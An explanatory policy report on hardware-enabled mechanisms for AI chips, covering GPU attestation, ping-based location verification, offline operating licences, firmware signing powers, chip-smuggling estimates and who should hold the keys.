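# Who Controls Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms on AI Chips, and Why Adoption Lags Behind Design

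## What the mechanisms are and where they came from

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function that reports on a computer chip or restricts its use for a policy purpose. It can be built into the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and governs its basic functions) or a security module attached to the chip. The chips at issue are the large processors that companies use to train and run AI models, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. A mechanism might show which country a GPU is in or how much computing it has done, or stop it from working once a permission has expired.

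*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines the term broadly. The definition covers network cards and switches as well as AI chips, and it includes firmware and driver updates that use security features already in the hardware. Including updates matters in practice because a new chip design can take several years to reach production, and factories meanwhile produce a growing number of chips with no mechanism.

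The techniques behind these mechanisms are already used in consumer electronics. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose security hardware blocks unauthorised applications. Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a security module to prevent cheating. The proposals for AI chips would use the same techniques to serve a government or a treaty partner on a machine that someone else owns.

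### How a chip proves what it is

Most of the proposals rely on features that Nvidia built for commercial use in confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a GPU in another company's data centre without trusting that company with the data. Nvidia introduced it with the generation of chips that includes the H100. Nvidia publishes only an outline of how it works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using patents, Nvidia's open-source drivers and the traffic between driver and chip on an H100 server.

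When an H100 powers on, a small security processor inside it starts first, running instructions from memory that nobody can rewrite. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this processor as the GPU's internal root of trust, meaning the part that other parts trust without proof and that checks everything loaded after it. The driver on the host computer sends the processor the address of the next piece of firmware, along with a digital signature that Nvidia made with its secret signing key. If the signature is valid, the processor starts the firmware, which then checks and loads the larger program that manages the GPU. If somebody has altered the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the start-up stops.

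Some of this firmware ships with ordinary driver releases, so Nvidia can change what a GPU does long after the sale if someone installs the update.

Signed firmware alone does not show an outsider which chip they are dealing with or what it is running. Each GPU therefore carries a device key, a secret unique to that chip. Nvidia burns the key into the silicon during manufacture, and only a security engine inside the GPU can read it. The GPU combines this key with measurements (cryptographic fingerprints) of the firmware it has loaded to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report. This signed report, called an attestation, identifies the chip and its software in a form an outsider can check.

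As Gu and colleagues reconstruct the procedure, the verifier (the party doing the checking) starts with a chain of five certificates that links the individual GPU to a root certificate issued by Nvidia. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the five. Then it requests the report, which has room for 64 measurements, and compares the measurements it contains with a list of approved values from another Nvidia server. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result, including the hardware model, whether secure start-up was on, and a one-time number that keeps anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

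Anyone can run a verifier, but Nvidia supplies nearly everything it relies on: the key in the silicon, the certificates, the revocation server and the approved values.

Nvidia's system was also not designed to do everything a government would want from it. Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the operator of the data centre, but it does not guarantee that the machine stays available. Gu and colleagues note that an operator can cut off service at will, so an owner can choose not to answer an attestation request. The design also does not aim to stop attackers who open the chip package and probe the inside. This is a problem for a regulator because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the attackers may be the users themselves, who have physical access to the hardware. Finally, even a perfect attestation does not show where the machine physically is, according to *Unprivileged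 Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a 2026 paper on GPU identity.

### The main kinds of mechanism

O'Gara and colleagues sort the proposals into four groups: workload reporting, limits on how chips connect, operating licences and location verification.

Workload reporting means signed statements about the work a chip has done. In the simplest version, the chip counts something, such as clock cycles, and signs the total. A more ambitious version would distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern, such as many chips running steadily near full capacity and exchanging data in characteristic ways. The most detailed version would let a developer prove that a training run left out certain data, or that a safety test took place, without handing over the model. The most likely user of such reports is a regulator enforcing a threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked,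 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Owners could try to cheat by mixing in irrelevant computation, or by splitting one training run across several data centres so that no single report looks large.

Limits on connection work because training a leading model takes a great many chips that exchange data at very high speed. In one design, the "fixed set", a group of chips can communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. This is simple in principle but awkward to run, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and need replacing. The alternative is an adjustable cap, where each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours before exchanging data, and only a trusted body can raise the number of neighbours allowed. Encrypted links would help, since whoever hands out the keys decides which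 chips can talk to each other. The H100 could encrypt its link to the host processor, and O'Gara and colleagues expected later chips to do the same for links between GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell generation now does, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia added that encryption to protect customers' data, and a cap on cluster size would still need its own rules and key management. The cap would also have to work against training methods that need less communication. If separate clusters each train on part of the data and only occasionally swap averaged results, a few compromised devices could carry the traffic between them.

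An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, after which the chip shuts down or continues at reduced capability. A meter on the chip tracks how much work the licence still allows. In a variant called offline licensing, the chip needs no live connection to the licence issuer. Intel On Demand is a related commercial system in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of Intel processors.

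Location verification has the most modest aim of the four mechanisms: to establish roughly where a chip is, or at least where it is not. Satellite navigation signals reach data centres poorly, and researchers have faked them with equipment that cost about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). An internet address is no better evidence, because an owner can route traffic through another country. Brass and Aarne prefer ping-based location verification, which times the chip's replies and has become the leading candidate.

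### Timing a reply

A server at a known place, usually called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that no other chip has and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, around two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the one-way trip takes T milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

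D = 200 × T.

The server halves the round-trip time to get the one-way limit. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 1,000 km.

Suppose an exporter has sold a GPU to a company in Singapore, and a landmark server there gets the GPU's signed reply after 3 milliseconds. The GPU is then no more than 300 km from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a signal through fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip, so the GPU cannot be in Shenzhen. It might be in Malaysia, since Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km from Singapore. The measurement therefore rules out China but does not confirm the buyer's declared address. China would be ruled out even if the signal had travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, because the limit would then be 450 km.

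Actual replies take longer than the formula assumes because the chip needs time to sign, equipment along the way delays traffic, and cables do not follow straight lines. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to a server in New York that covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. If the GPU in Singapore answers after 40 milliseconds, because of a bad connection or because the owner has slowed the reply on purpose, the limit becomes 4,000 km. That distance includes Shenzhen, so the reply no longer rules out that the chip is in China.

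Handling slow replies is a policy question as well as an engineering one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a chip as being in a forbidden place whenever the timing fails to rule that out. Owners would then gain nothing by adding delay, but the rule would also wrongly flag honest owners whose chips reply slowly. Brass and Aarne expected that under the strictest version of the test, which uses the speed of light in a vacuum, chips close enough to pass would often fail, perhaps in more than half of cases. More landmarks near the chip would help, as would repeated pings. An unsigned technical outline that builds on Brass and Aarne's study and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes sending about 20 pings in a row and counting only the fastest, so that brief congestion doesn't affect the result.

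A verifier could also calibrate the test by measuring how long replies usually take in a region and drawing a tighter circle. But a smuggler with a private fibre line, which avoids congestion and detours, could then reply faster than usual and make the chip look closer to the landmark than it is. A circle based only on the speed of light doesn't have this weakness, but it is looser and leaves many chips unconfirmed even when their owners report their location truthfully.

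The timing of a reply helps locate a GPU only if the reply came from that GPU. A GPU generally depends on the computer's main processor to handle the network connection, so the outline requires that processor to pass on only replies the GPU has signed. This works only if the signing key stays secret. Someone who extracted it could have a machine in Singapore answer for a GPU in Shenzhen, making the GPU appear to be in Singapore. To address this risk, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying GPUs by hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

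### Export controls and the chips that went missing

Ideas for governing AI through hardware have several motives, including verifying international agreements, but the immediate pressure came from US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it tightened the rules and extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries it suspected of passing chips on. During that revision, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models. It indicated that chips with such features might be exempt from the restrictions.

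In April 2025 Commerce began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it lifted the restriction in July. In its AI Action Plan, published that month, the White House told the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. Members of Congress had already introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make this verification compulsory.

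Enforcement was the weak point throughout. Exporters check buyers against an official list of banned organisations, but CNAS notes that a smuggler can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to get it listed. After the sale, neither the exporter nor the government can reliably tell who holds the chips, so diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow, can look like ordinary business. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, cited reporting that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. A signed reply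 from the chip would be much harder to counterfeit than a serial-number sticker.

The number of chips smuggled to China is uncertain, and the figures in circulation are less reliable than they look. The best-known figure, 140,000 chips in 2024, comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. It is the median of a simulated range that runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The simulation covers two routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, genuine cloud companies set up as fronts buy in bulk and send part of their stock to China. Grunewald and Fist took inputs such as order sizes from press reports where they could, and guessed the rest within wide bounds. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found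 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a newer report from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a faster chip counts for more than one. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China.

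Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. For diversion, its researchers collected indictments and investigative reports that together allege some 282,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing. They reduced this figure to account for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%. For resale, they multiplied the number of vendors in China by the volume each might sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

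| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

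The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, which reruns the CNAS model and includes an estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. The database of cases provides more independent evidence, but two allegations make up almost nine-tenths of its total.

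The larger of them concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors have charged several of its employees over $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers sold to a pass-through company, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Press reports say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, though the gap may have an innocent explanation.

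Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as claiming in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That is hard to reconcile with the indictments, or with a smaller case in which a plea deal covers about 1,800 H100-equivalents believed to have reached China. Smuggling on a significant scale seems well established, though its size is uncertain by a factor of five or more.

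The Megaspeed discrepancy is close to an ideal case for location verification. If those 50,000 GPUs had to answer a server in Malaysia every week, someone would know which ones still could. A chip that can report its position or stop working gives power to whoever can configure, update, inspect or disable that function. That may be the manufacturer, the owner, a government or several of them together. The first question is who has authority over a mechanism once it is installed. The second is what must happen before a working design is put into use, given that H100s already ship with a device key and can sign a reply.

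## The keys and the powers they give

A company that buys an H100 can move it, rent it out or unplug it, but cannot run its own firmware on it, because the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Control over an installed mechanism is similarly divided, into four powers: configuring its rules, disabling the chip or revoking its trusted status, updating the firmware, and reading the reports. On a commercial GPU today, the data centre operator holds some of these powers and Nvidia holds the rest.

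| Power | What confers it on an H100 | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Configure the rules | Administrator access to the server | The operator, within the settings Nvidia built in |
| Disable or revoke | Physical control of the machine; Nvidia's certificate-status server | The operator can cut the power; Nvidia can withdraw trusted status |
| Update the firmware | Nvidia's signing key, plus administrator access to install | Nvidia writes and signs; the operator installs |
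| Read the reports | Access to the GPU, plus Nvidia's reference data | Whoever runs the verifier, with data from Nvidia |

### Who holds the powers today

Most of the proposals would build on confidential computing, an H100 feature with three settings. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, lists them as off, on, and a developer mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters. The hypervisor, the software that divides a server among virtual machines, selects the setting. The command can come from the host computer or from a separate management processor on the motherboard, and it takes effect when the GPU resets. Whoever administers the server can therefore choose the setting, although Nvidia decided what the settings would be. A government that wanted to cap the size of a cluster would need a new setting and a way to keep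 the operator from changing it.

Nvidia can revoke the certificates it issues for its own devices. When a verifier checks a certificate, Nvidia's server returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, where the sample response is valid for one day. Nvidia can also revoke software. If a check shows that a driver or the VBIOS (the firmware that initialises the card) has been revoked, the user must switch to an unrevoked version, according to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

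This kind of revocation doesn't stop a chip from working, because the server answers a verifier's query and sends nothing to the GPU. A customer who insists on a valid certificate will refuse to use a revoked GPU, but an owner who never runs the check can keep using it.

Nvidia controls updates much more tightly. The signature check covers all the firmware on the GPU, according to Nertney, and once the firmware has loaded, hardware protections keep anyone from changing it until the next reset. Nvidia built this system over several generations. The V100 authenticated its start-up firmware, the T4 encrypted it, and Ampere systems added an external microcontroller that checks whether a firmware version is still valid. With the H100's generation, Nvidia put a root of trust on the chip itself. Nvidia added the encryption to keep attackers from searching the firmware for flaws, but it would also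 make that search difficult for a regulator without the decryption key.

Reading a report requires access to the GPU and reference data from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes a cloud service in which the company checks reports itself. Customers who would rather not send their reports to Nvidia have alternatives, but these still depend on the company. Intel offers a service that can verify an Nvidia GPU locally, using reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of the same data and runs on the premises of customers who have an agreement with Nvidia. Nvidia also collects the IP addresses of anyone who uses its own verification service, under that service's privacy notice.

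The device key is a special case because nobody should have a copy of it. According to Nertney, Nvidia destroys every copy outside the chip during manufacture and keeps only the matching public key. If so, not even Nvidia can sign a report in the name of an existing GPU. It could still sign reports for a made-up GPU, because it issues the certificates used to authenticate real ones. Outsiders also have to trust Nvidia's claim that it destroyed the copies.

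### Why the power to update can override the rest

The firmware signer is arguably the most powerful party if two things are true. First, the chip runs any validly signed firmware whose version is not too old. Second, the firmware implements the mechanism's rules, including the code that checks a licence, counts the work done or assembles a report. Whoever signs the firmware can then rewrite every other party's powers.

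*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes that a regulator sign operating licences and that the chip check each signature against the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. Only the regulator can issue a licence, but the manufacturer could release firmware that contains somebody else's key, accepts every licence, or does not require one. The regulator's power therefore depends on the manufacturer continuing to ship firmware that enforces the licences.

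The first premise is well supported for Nvidia's GPUs, since Nvidia's documents describe the signature check. The second premise is true of any mechanism delivered as a firmware update, the only kind that could be added to chips already in data centres.

However, signing firmware only allows it to run on the chip. Someone with access to the machine still has to install it, so an owner who dislikes a new release can keep running the old one, at least for a while. Removing a mechanism therefore requires both the signer and the owner.

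This makes the argument stronger for loosening a rule than for tightening one. An owner will readily install firmware that removes a restriction, but the signer or a government needs leverage to get the owner to install a new one. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export decisions. Nvidia could also revoke the old version, but that would only affect owners whose customers check for revoked firmware.

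A regulator might at least notice a firmware change it had not approved, because the GPU's attestation would contain an unfamiliar fingerprint. To spot that fingerprint, the regulator would need its own list of approved ones, built by examining the firmware independently. If it used Nvidia's reference values instead, Nvidia could approve its own change by adding the new fingerprint to them.

Rollback protection restricts the chip's owner more than the firmware's signer. The chip keeps a counter that can only go up and rejects firmware with a version number below it. For example, according to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Nvidia does not support going back to version 1.7.1 or earlier of the firmware for Hopper server boards for customers who use its Secure AI features with version 1.8.0 or later. A licensing scheme needs rollback protection because otherwise an owner could reinstall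 firmware from before the licence check existed. But the signer chooses the version numbers, so the counter never blocks a new release. The chip also accepts a flawed release if its version number is high enough, and Petrie points out that owners could exploit such a release indefinitely on any chip whose counter nobody had raised.

Requiring the owner's approval would limit Nvidia's control over firmware. If a chip accepted new firmware only with a second signature, made with a key the owner controls, Nvidia's signature alone would not be enough. An owner who feared that a government might press Nvidia to add a restriction could refuse the update. This would not help a regulator, because the owner is the party most likely to approve firmware that lacks a licence check. To protect its powers, the regulator would need its own signature to be required too, which leads to proposals for splitting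 control among several key holders.

Rules fixed in silicon are the most serious challenge to the argument. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, describes a later design by Petrie that scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls logic that the chip needs to work and checks licences against a public key fixed in read-only memory. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. No firmware update could change the keys in those blocks, so the firmware signer could no longer replace the regulator's key.

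The dominant power would still exist, but it would pass to whoever has the private key that matches the public key in the silicon, and before that to whoever chose the key when the chip was designed. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If the private key leaked, an update could not put a new public key into chips already in use. The design also helps only with future chips. For the GPUs now in data centres, a licensing rule would have to be in firmware, so the argument about the signer still applies.

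### What happened when Nvidia lost two signing certificates

So far the signer has been a company that keeps its keys private, but Nvidia lost control of some of its keys in February 2022. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* quotes Nvidia as saying it learned of an intrusion on 23 February. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reported that a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data and published about 20 gigabytes. The published files included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and within days security researchers were finding malware signed with them.

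Both certificates had already expired. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2022) lists them as valid from September 2011 to September 2014 and from July 2015 to July 2018. Windows still accepted them for drivers because, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, only certificates issued after 29 July 2015 needed a trusted timestamp to remain usable after expiry. The newer of the two stolen certificates became valid on 27 July 2015, two days before the cut-off.

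These certificates signed drivers and other programs that run under Windows, not the firmware inside a GPU. VeriSign, an outside certificate company, had issued both certificates, whereas the chain of certificates in an H100 leads to Nvidia's own root. A criminal could use them to make malware look like an Nvidia driver, but not to load altered firmware onto a chip. The theft therefore did not involve the keys that would protect a licensing scheme.

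The 2022 break-in at Nvidia still shows that an attack on a large chip company can expose signing credentials. A thief with the firmware key could make a version without the licence check look genuine, and Petrie notes that an attacker might get the same result by recruiting an employee. The case also shows that an expiry date works only if the machine checking the credential enforces it. In 2022 that machine ran Windows, whose rules Nvidia did not control.

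### Offline licensing by firmware update

Petrie's paper is the most detailed account of how firmware could make an existing GPU require a license to run. Earlier reports had proposed offline licensing in outline. Petrie looked for the simplest version that could be ready within a year, preferably as an update for chips that companies had already bought.

The design has three hardware requirements. The chip must verify firmware before running it, so that the owner cannot substitute another version. It must have rollback protection, so that the owner cannot return to an older version. It must also have secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and is hard for an attacker to alter, to record which licences the chip has used. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 mentions code authentication and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip also has secure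 memory, since rollback protection has to store a version number somewhere, but could not tell how much of that memory is free.

An operating licence in this scheme is a small file containing the identity of the chip it is for, a licence number, and the number of clock cycles it allows. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz would use up in just under eight days.

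To get a licence, the owner collects the identity numbers of its chips and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator can also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If it approves, it signs the licences with its private key. The manufacturer then distributes them from its existing servers, so the regulator doesn't have to run much infrastructure. Petrie would not let the manufacturer decide who gets a licence, because a company has commercial reasons not to refuse its customers. Since the licence is a file, someone can carry it to a machine with no network connection.

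When the chip starts up, it first verifies its firmware and then looks for a licence in its memory. It makes four checks:

- the identity number in the licence matches the chip's own;
- the licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before;
- the allowance is a reasonable number, for example not negative;
- the signature matches the regulator's public key in the firmware.

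If a licence passes, the chip records the licence's number as used and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and will not compute.

The chip's record of used licences must be irreversible, because an owner who could restore the memory to an earlier state could use the same licence repeatedly. Petrie prefers to keep the record in spare electronic fuses, which the chip can blow but nobody can reset. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, which limits how many licences it can accept in its lifetime. If each licence took one bit, 60 bits would be enough for five years of monthly licences. But in the basic design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off, so every restart would require a new licence and use another bit.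 Longer licences would save fuses but weaken control.

Alternatively, the chip can generate a random request each time it starts, and the regulator signs and returns it. The chip then needs no record of old licences, because an old reply will not match a new request. However, the chip depends more on the regulator, since it cannot restart without a new reply.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. Petrie argues that this might be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. Petrie acknowledges that these are rough guesses, made without access to Nvidia's internal designs.

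Petrie also admits that physical attacks could defeat the system on existing hardware. Someone who tampers with a chip might interfere with the meter or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie argues that these attacks may need expensive equipment and delicate work, so they would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The argument is plausible for small smugglers but less reassuring for a state-backed buyer with a good laboratory, and nobody can test it properly until the firmware exists.

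If the regulator's private key leaked, anyone who had it could issue valid licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators to reduce this risk. Chip owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could demand an attestation that the chip has used its old licences before granting more.

### Designs since 2024

Later work has mostly kept Petrie's licence and looked for stronger hardware to enforce it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licences internationally as a "pause button" that governments could press by declining to renew them. Its licences would count computing operations instead of clock cycles, which ties them to the size of a training run. According to the paper, a firmware version would be quick to introduce but might not withstand tampering by well-resourced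 actors. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that licences could instead count memory transfers, and that they could be useful in countries where the risk of chip theft or re-export is high.

Besides the security blocks in silicon, Ansari describes FlexHEG, a design by Petrie and others that puts enforcement in a separate processor. This "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor everything that goes in or out. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip. Its designers recommend building it from open-source security components such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so outsiders could examine the logic. They expect high physical security to take several years to achieve, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how much the monitoring would slow the chip down.

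Progress from paper to product has been slow. In April 2026 Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as needing research and development, a category for technically plausible ideas without working prototypes. Hardware that could stop a government is therefore years away. Ansari rated licensing that builds on the security features of current GPUs "near-term", but only where it doesn't have to resist a determined state. A firmware version of this licensing might stop ordinary resellers.

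### Revocation by command and by expiry

A regulator that discovers a smuggled chip can send it a command to stop, or let its current licence expire and refuse to issue another. A command works immediately if it arrives, but the smuggler can block it by disconnecting the chip from the network. This method also requires a permanent channel through which somebody can switch off other people's hardware, which is what the dispute over kill switches is about. Expiry needs no such channel because the chip stops unless it receives a new licence. Disconnecting the chip only makes renewal harder.

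The disadvantage is delay, since a chip diverted on day 10 of a 90-day licence runs for 80 more days. A shorter licence reduces the delay but requires more renewals. With 30-day licences, each chip needs about 12.2 renewals a year (365 ÷ 30), so 10,000 chips need about 122,000.

| Licence length | Longest run after diversion | Average run after diversion | Renewals a year for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
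| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 521,000 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 122,000 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 41,000 |
| 365 days | 365 days | 182.5 days | 10,000 |

The averages assume that diversion is equally likely on any day of the licence, and all the delays assume that the regulator discovers it before the next renewal. Otherwise, the chip gets a new licence and keeps running. Expiry only limits the damage once diversion is detected, so a regulator would want some evidence of the chip's location before renewing.

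Software can handle most of the renewals, which makes their number less daunting. Checking that the application is truthful takes the most work, but a regulator could do that once for a whole data centre.

The table also assumes licences that end on a calendar date, which requires a clock the owner cannot set back. Petrie's licences count cycles instead, so they don't run down while a chip sits in a crate. But a smuggler has to unplug a chip to ship it, and in the basic design unplugging it erases the rest of its current licence. Petrie treats this loss as an inconvenience for lawful owners, though it would also make smuggled chips less useful on arrival. Spare licences in the chip's memory would not be erased, which is another reason for a regulator to issue only a few at a time.

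Expiry makes lawful users dependent on the issuer. Suppose 10,000 chips in a data centre have 30-day licences with evenly staggered end dates, and the issuer's server goes down. If the owner renews each licence on its last day, about 333 more chips stop each day of the outage. If all the licences end on the same date, an outage on that date stops all 10,000 chips at once. Renewing a week early would cover an outage of up to a week, but it would also give a diverted chip up to an extra week of use. The same trade-off applies to an emergency reserve of licences.

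### Failing open and failing closed

An outage is one example of a check giving no clear answer. In such cases, a mechanism that fails open lets the chip continue, while one that fails closed stops it. The choice matters because a regulator often cannot tell an accidental fault from a deliberate one. For example, the server loses contact with the chip whether a network cable has broken or a smuggler has unplugged it.

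A mechanism that fails open is easy to evade, because the owner only has to keep the check from finishing. One that fails closed is harder to evade, but every fault in the system disrupts lawful users. Offline licensing fails closed by design. Nvidia's attestation leaves the customer to decide whether to use a GPU after seeing the result, and what to do when the certificate server returns "unknown" or an isolated data centre has only an old copy of the revocation list.

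A GPU can fail attestation without any tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia introduced a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels so that the chip can stay in service. The repair changes the measurements in the GPU's attestation, and drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the new values, so genuine, working GPUs could fail the check. Nvidia told customers that these failures were not a security vulnerability. Under a fail-closed rule, though, a customer might have lost use of the GPU until someone identified the cause.

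Ansari describes one intermediate option, a RAND proposal in which a GPU with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its performance, so that the owner could still run diagnostics and request a renewal. A smuggler would need 100 of these restricted chips to get the output of one at full performance. A regulator could also allow a grace period after a failed check, long enough to replace a driver or repair a connection, but a smuggler would get the same extra time.

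## Maker, owner or government as the single key holder

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), one of the two reports on which Petrie built, would have "the manufacturer (or a regulator)" renew a chip's operating licence. In it, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers propose a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence for that particular chip.

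The report's summary gives two examples of when this power would be useful: when the owner acquired the chip in breach of an export control agreement, or when the user refuses to take part in a legally required check. It also notes that a government could require the hardware now and leave it unused until a need arose. Buyers would then be accepting a power before anyone had settled how it would be used, so it matters a good deal who holds it.

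An owner whose renewal was refused would probably find it hard to challenge the decision. If Nvidia refused, an owner that bought directly from Nvidia could sue under the contract, but the contract could limit Nvidia's liability, and an owner that bought from a reseller might have no contract with Nvidia. If BIS refused, the owner would have to challenge a government action, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind US controls on chip exports, exempts actions taken under it from the judicial review that the Administrative Procedure Act normally allows.

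Whether BIS or an American manufacturer such as Nvidia holds the key matters less to an owner who fears the US government. If Nvidia held it, the government could still order Nvidia to withhold a renewal, provided it had the legal authority. Nvidia could also refuse on its own, so two parties could block a renewal instead of one.

### The chip maker

The best case for giving the maker the key starts with its technical competence. Nvidia already signs firmware, runs certificate servers and knows the identity of every GPU it has made, whereas BIS would have to build or borrow these capabilities. The maker is also a single, identifiable company, so a legislature can impose duties on it. And it has a commercial reason to be careful, since customers would stop buying chips that failed without good cause.

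Giving a company this kind of job has precedents. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that airlines check passenger lists and banks verify identities to prevent money laundering. The brief's recommendations carry a disclaimer that they are not the UN's own views.

But a chip maker that can sign licences may not know who should get them. Many of Nvidia's chips reach their users through server makers and resellers, as in the Supermicro case, so the company may not know who has them. It can find out more by investigating, as it did when it counted the GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. That count left 50,000 unexplained, and someone had to judge what the gap meant.

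A legislature's power over the maker also depends on where the maker is based. Courts in a customer's country could exercise jurisdiction over Nvidia's local subsidiary and sales. But if they ordered Nvidia to renew a licence that the US government had ordered it to withhold, Nvidia would have to disobey one of them, and the US government decides whether it can export at all.

The fear of losing customers is the weakest part of the case for the maker, because it also discourages the maker from refusing a profitable customer. Petrie would therefore rather have a regulator decide. CNAS compares operating licences to the product licences that unlock proprietary software, which software companies charge for. A maker that alone controlled renewals could also be tempted to charge for continued use, or to refuse renewal to anyone who bought second-hand.

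A law could deal with both temptations by setting the criteria for renewal and fining a maker that ignored them. Airlines and banks work under rules like these. But the government would then make the decisions and the maker would carry them out, so these precedents support using the maker as an agent rather than letting it decide.

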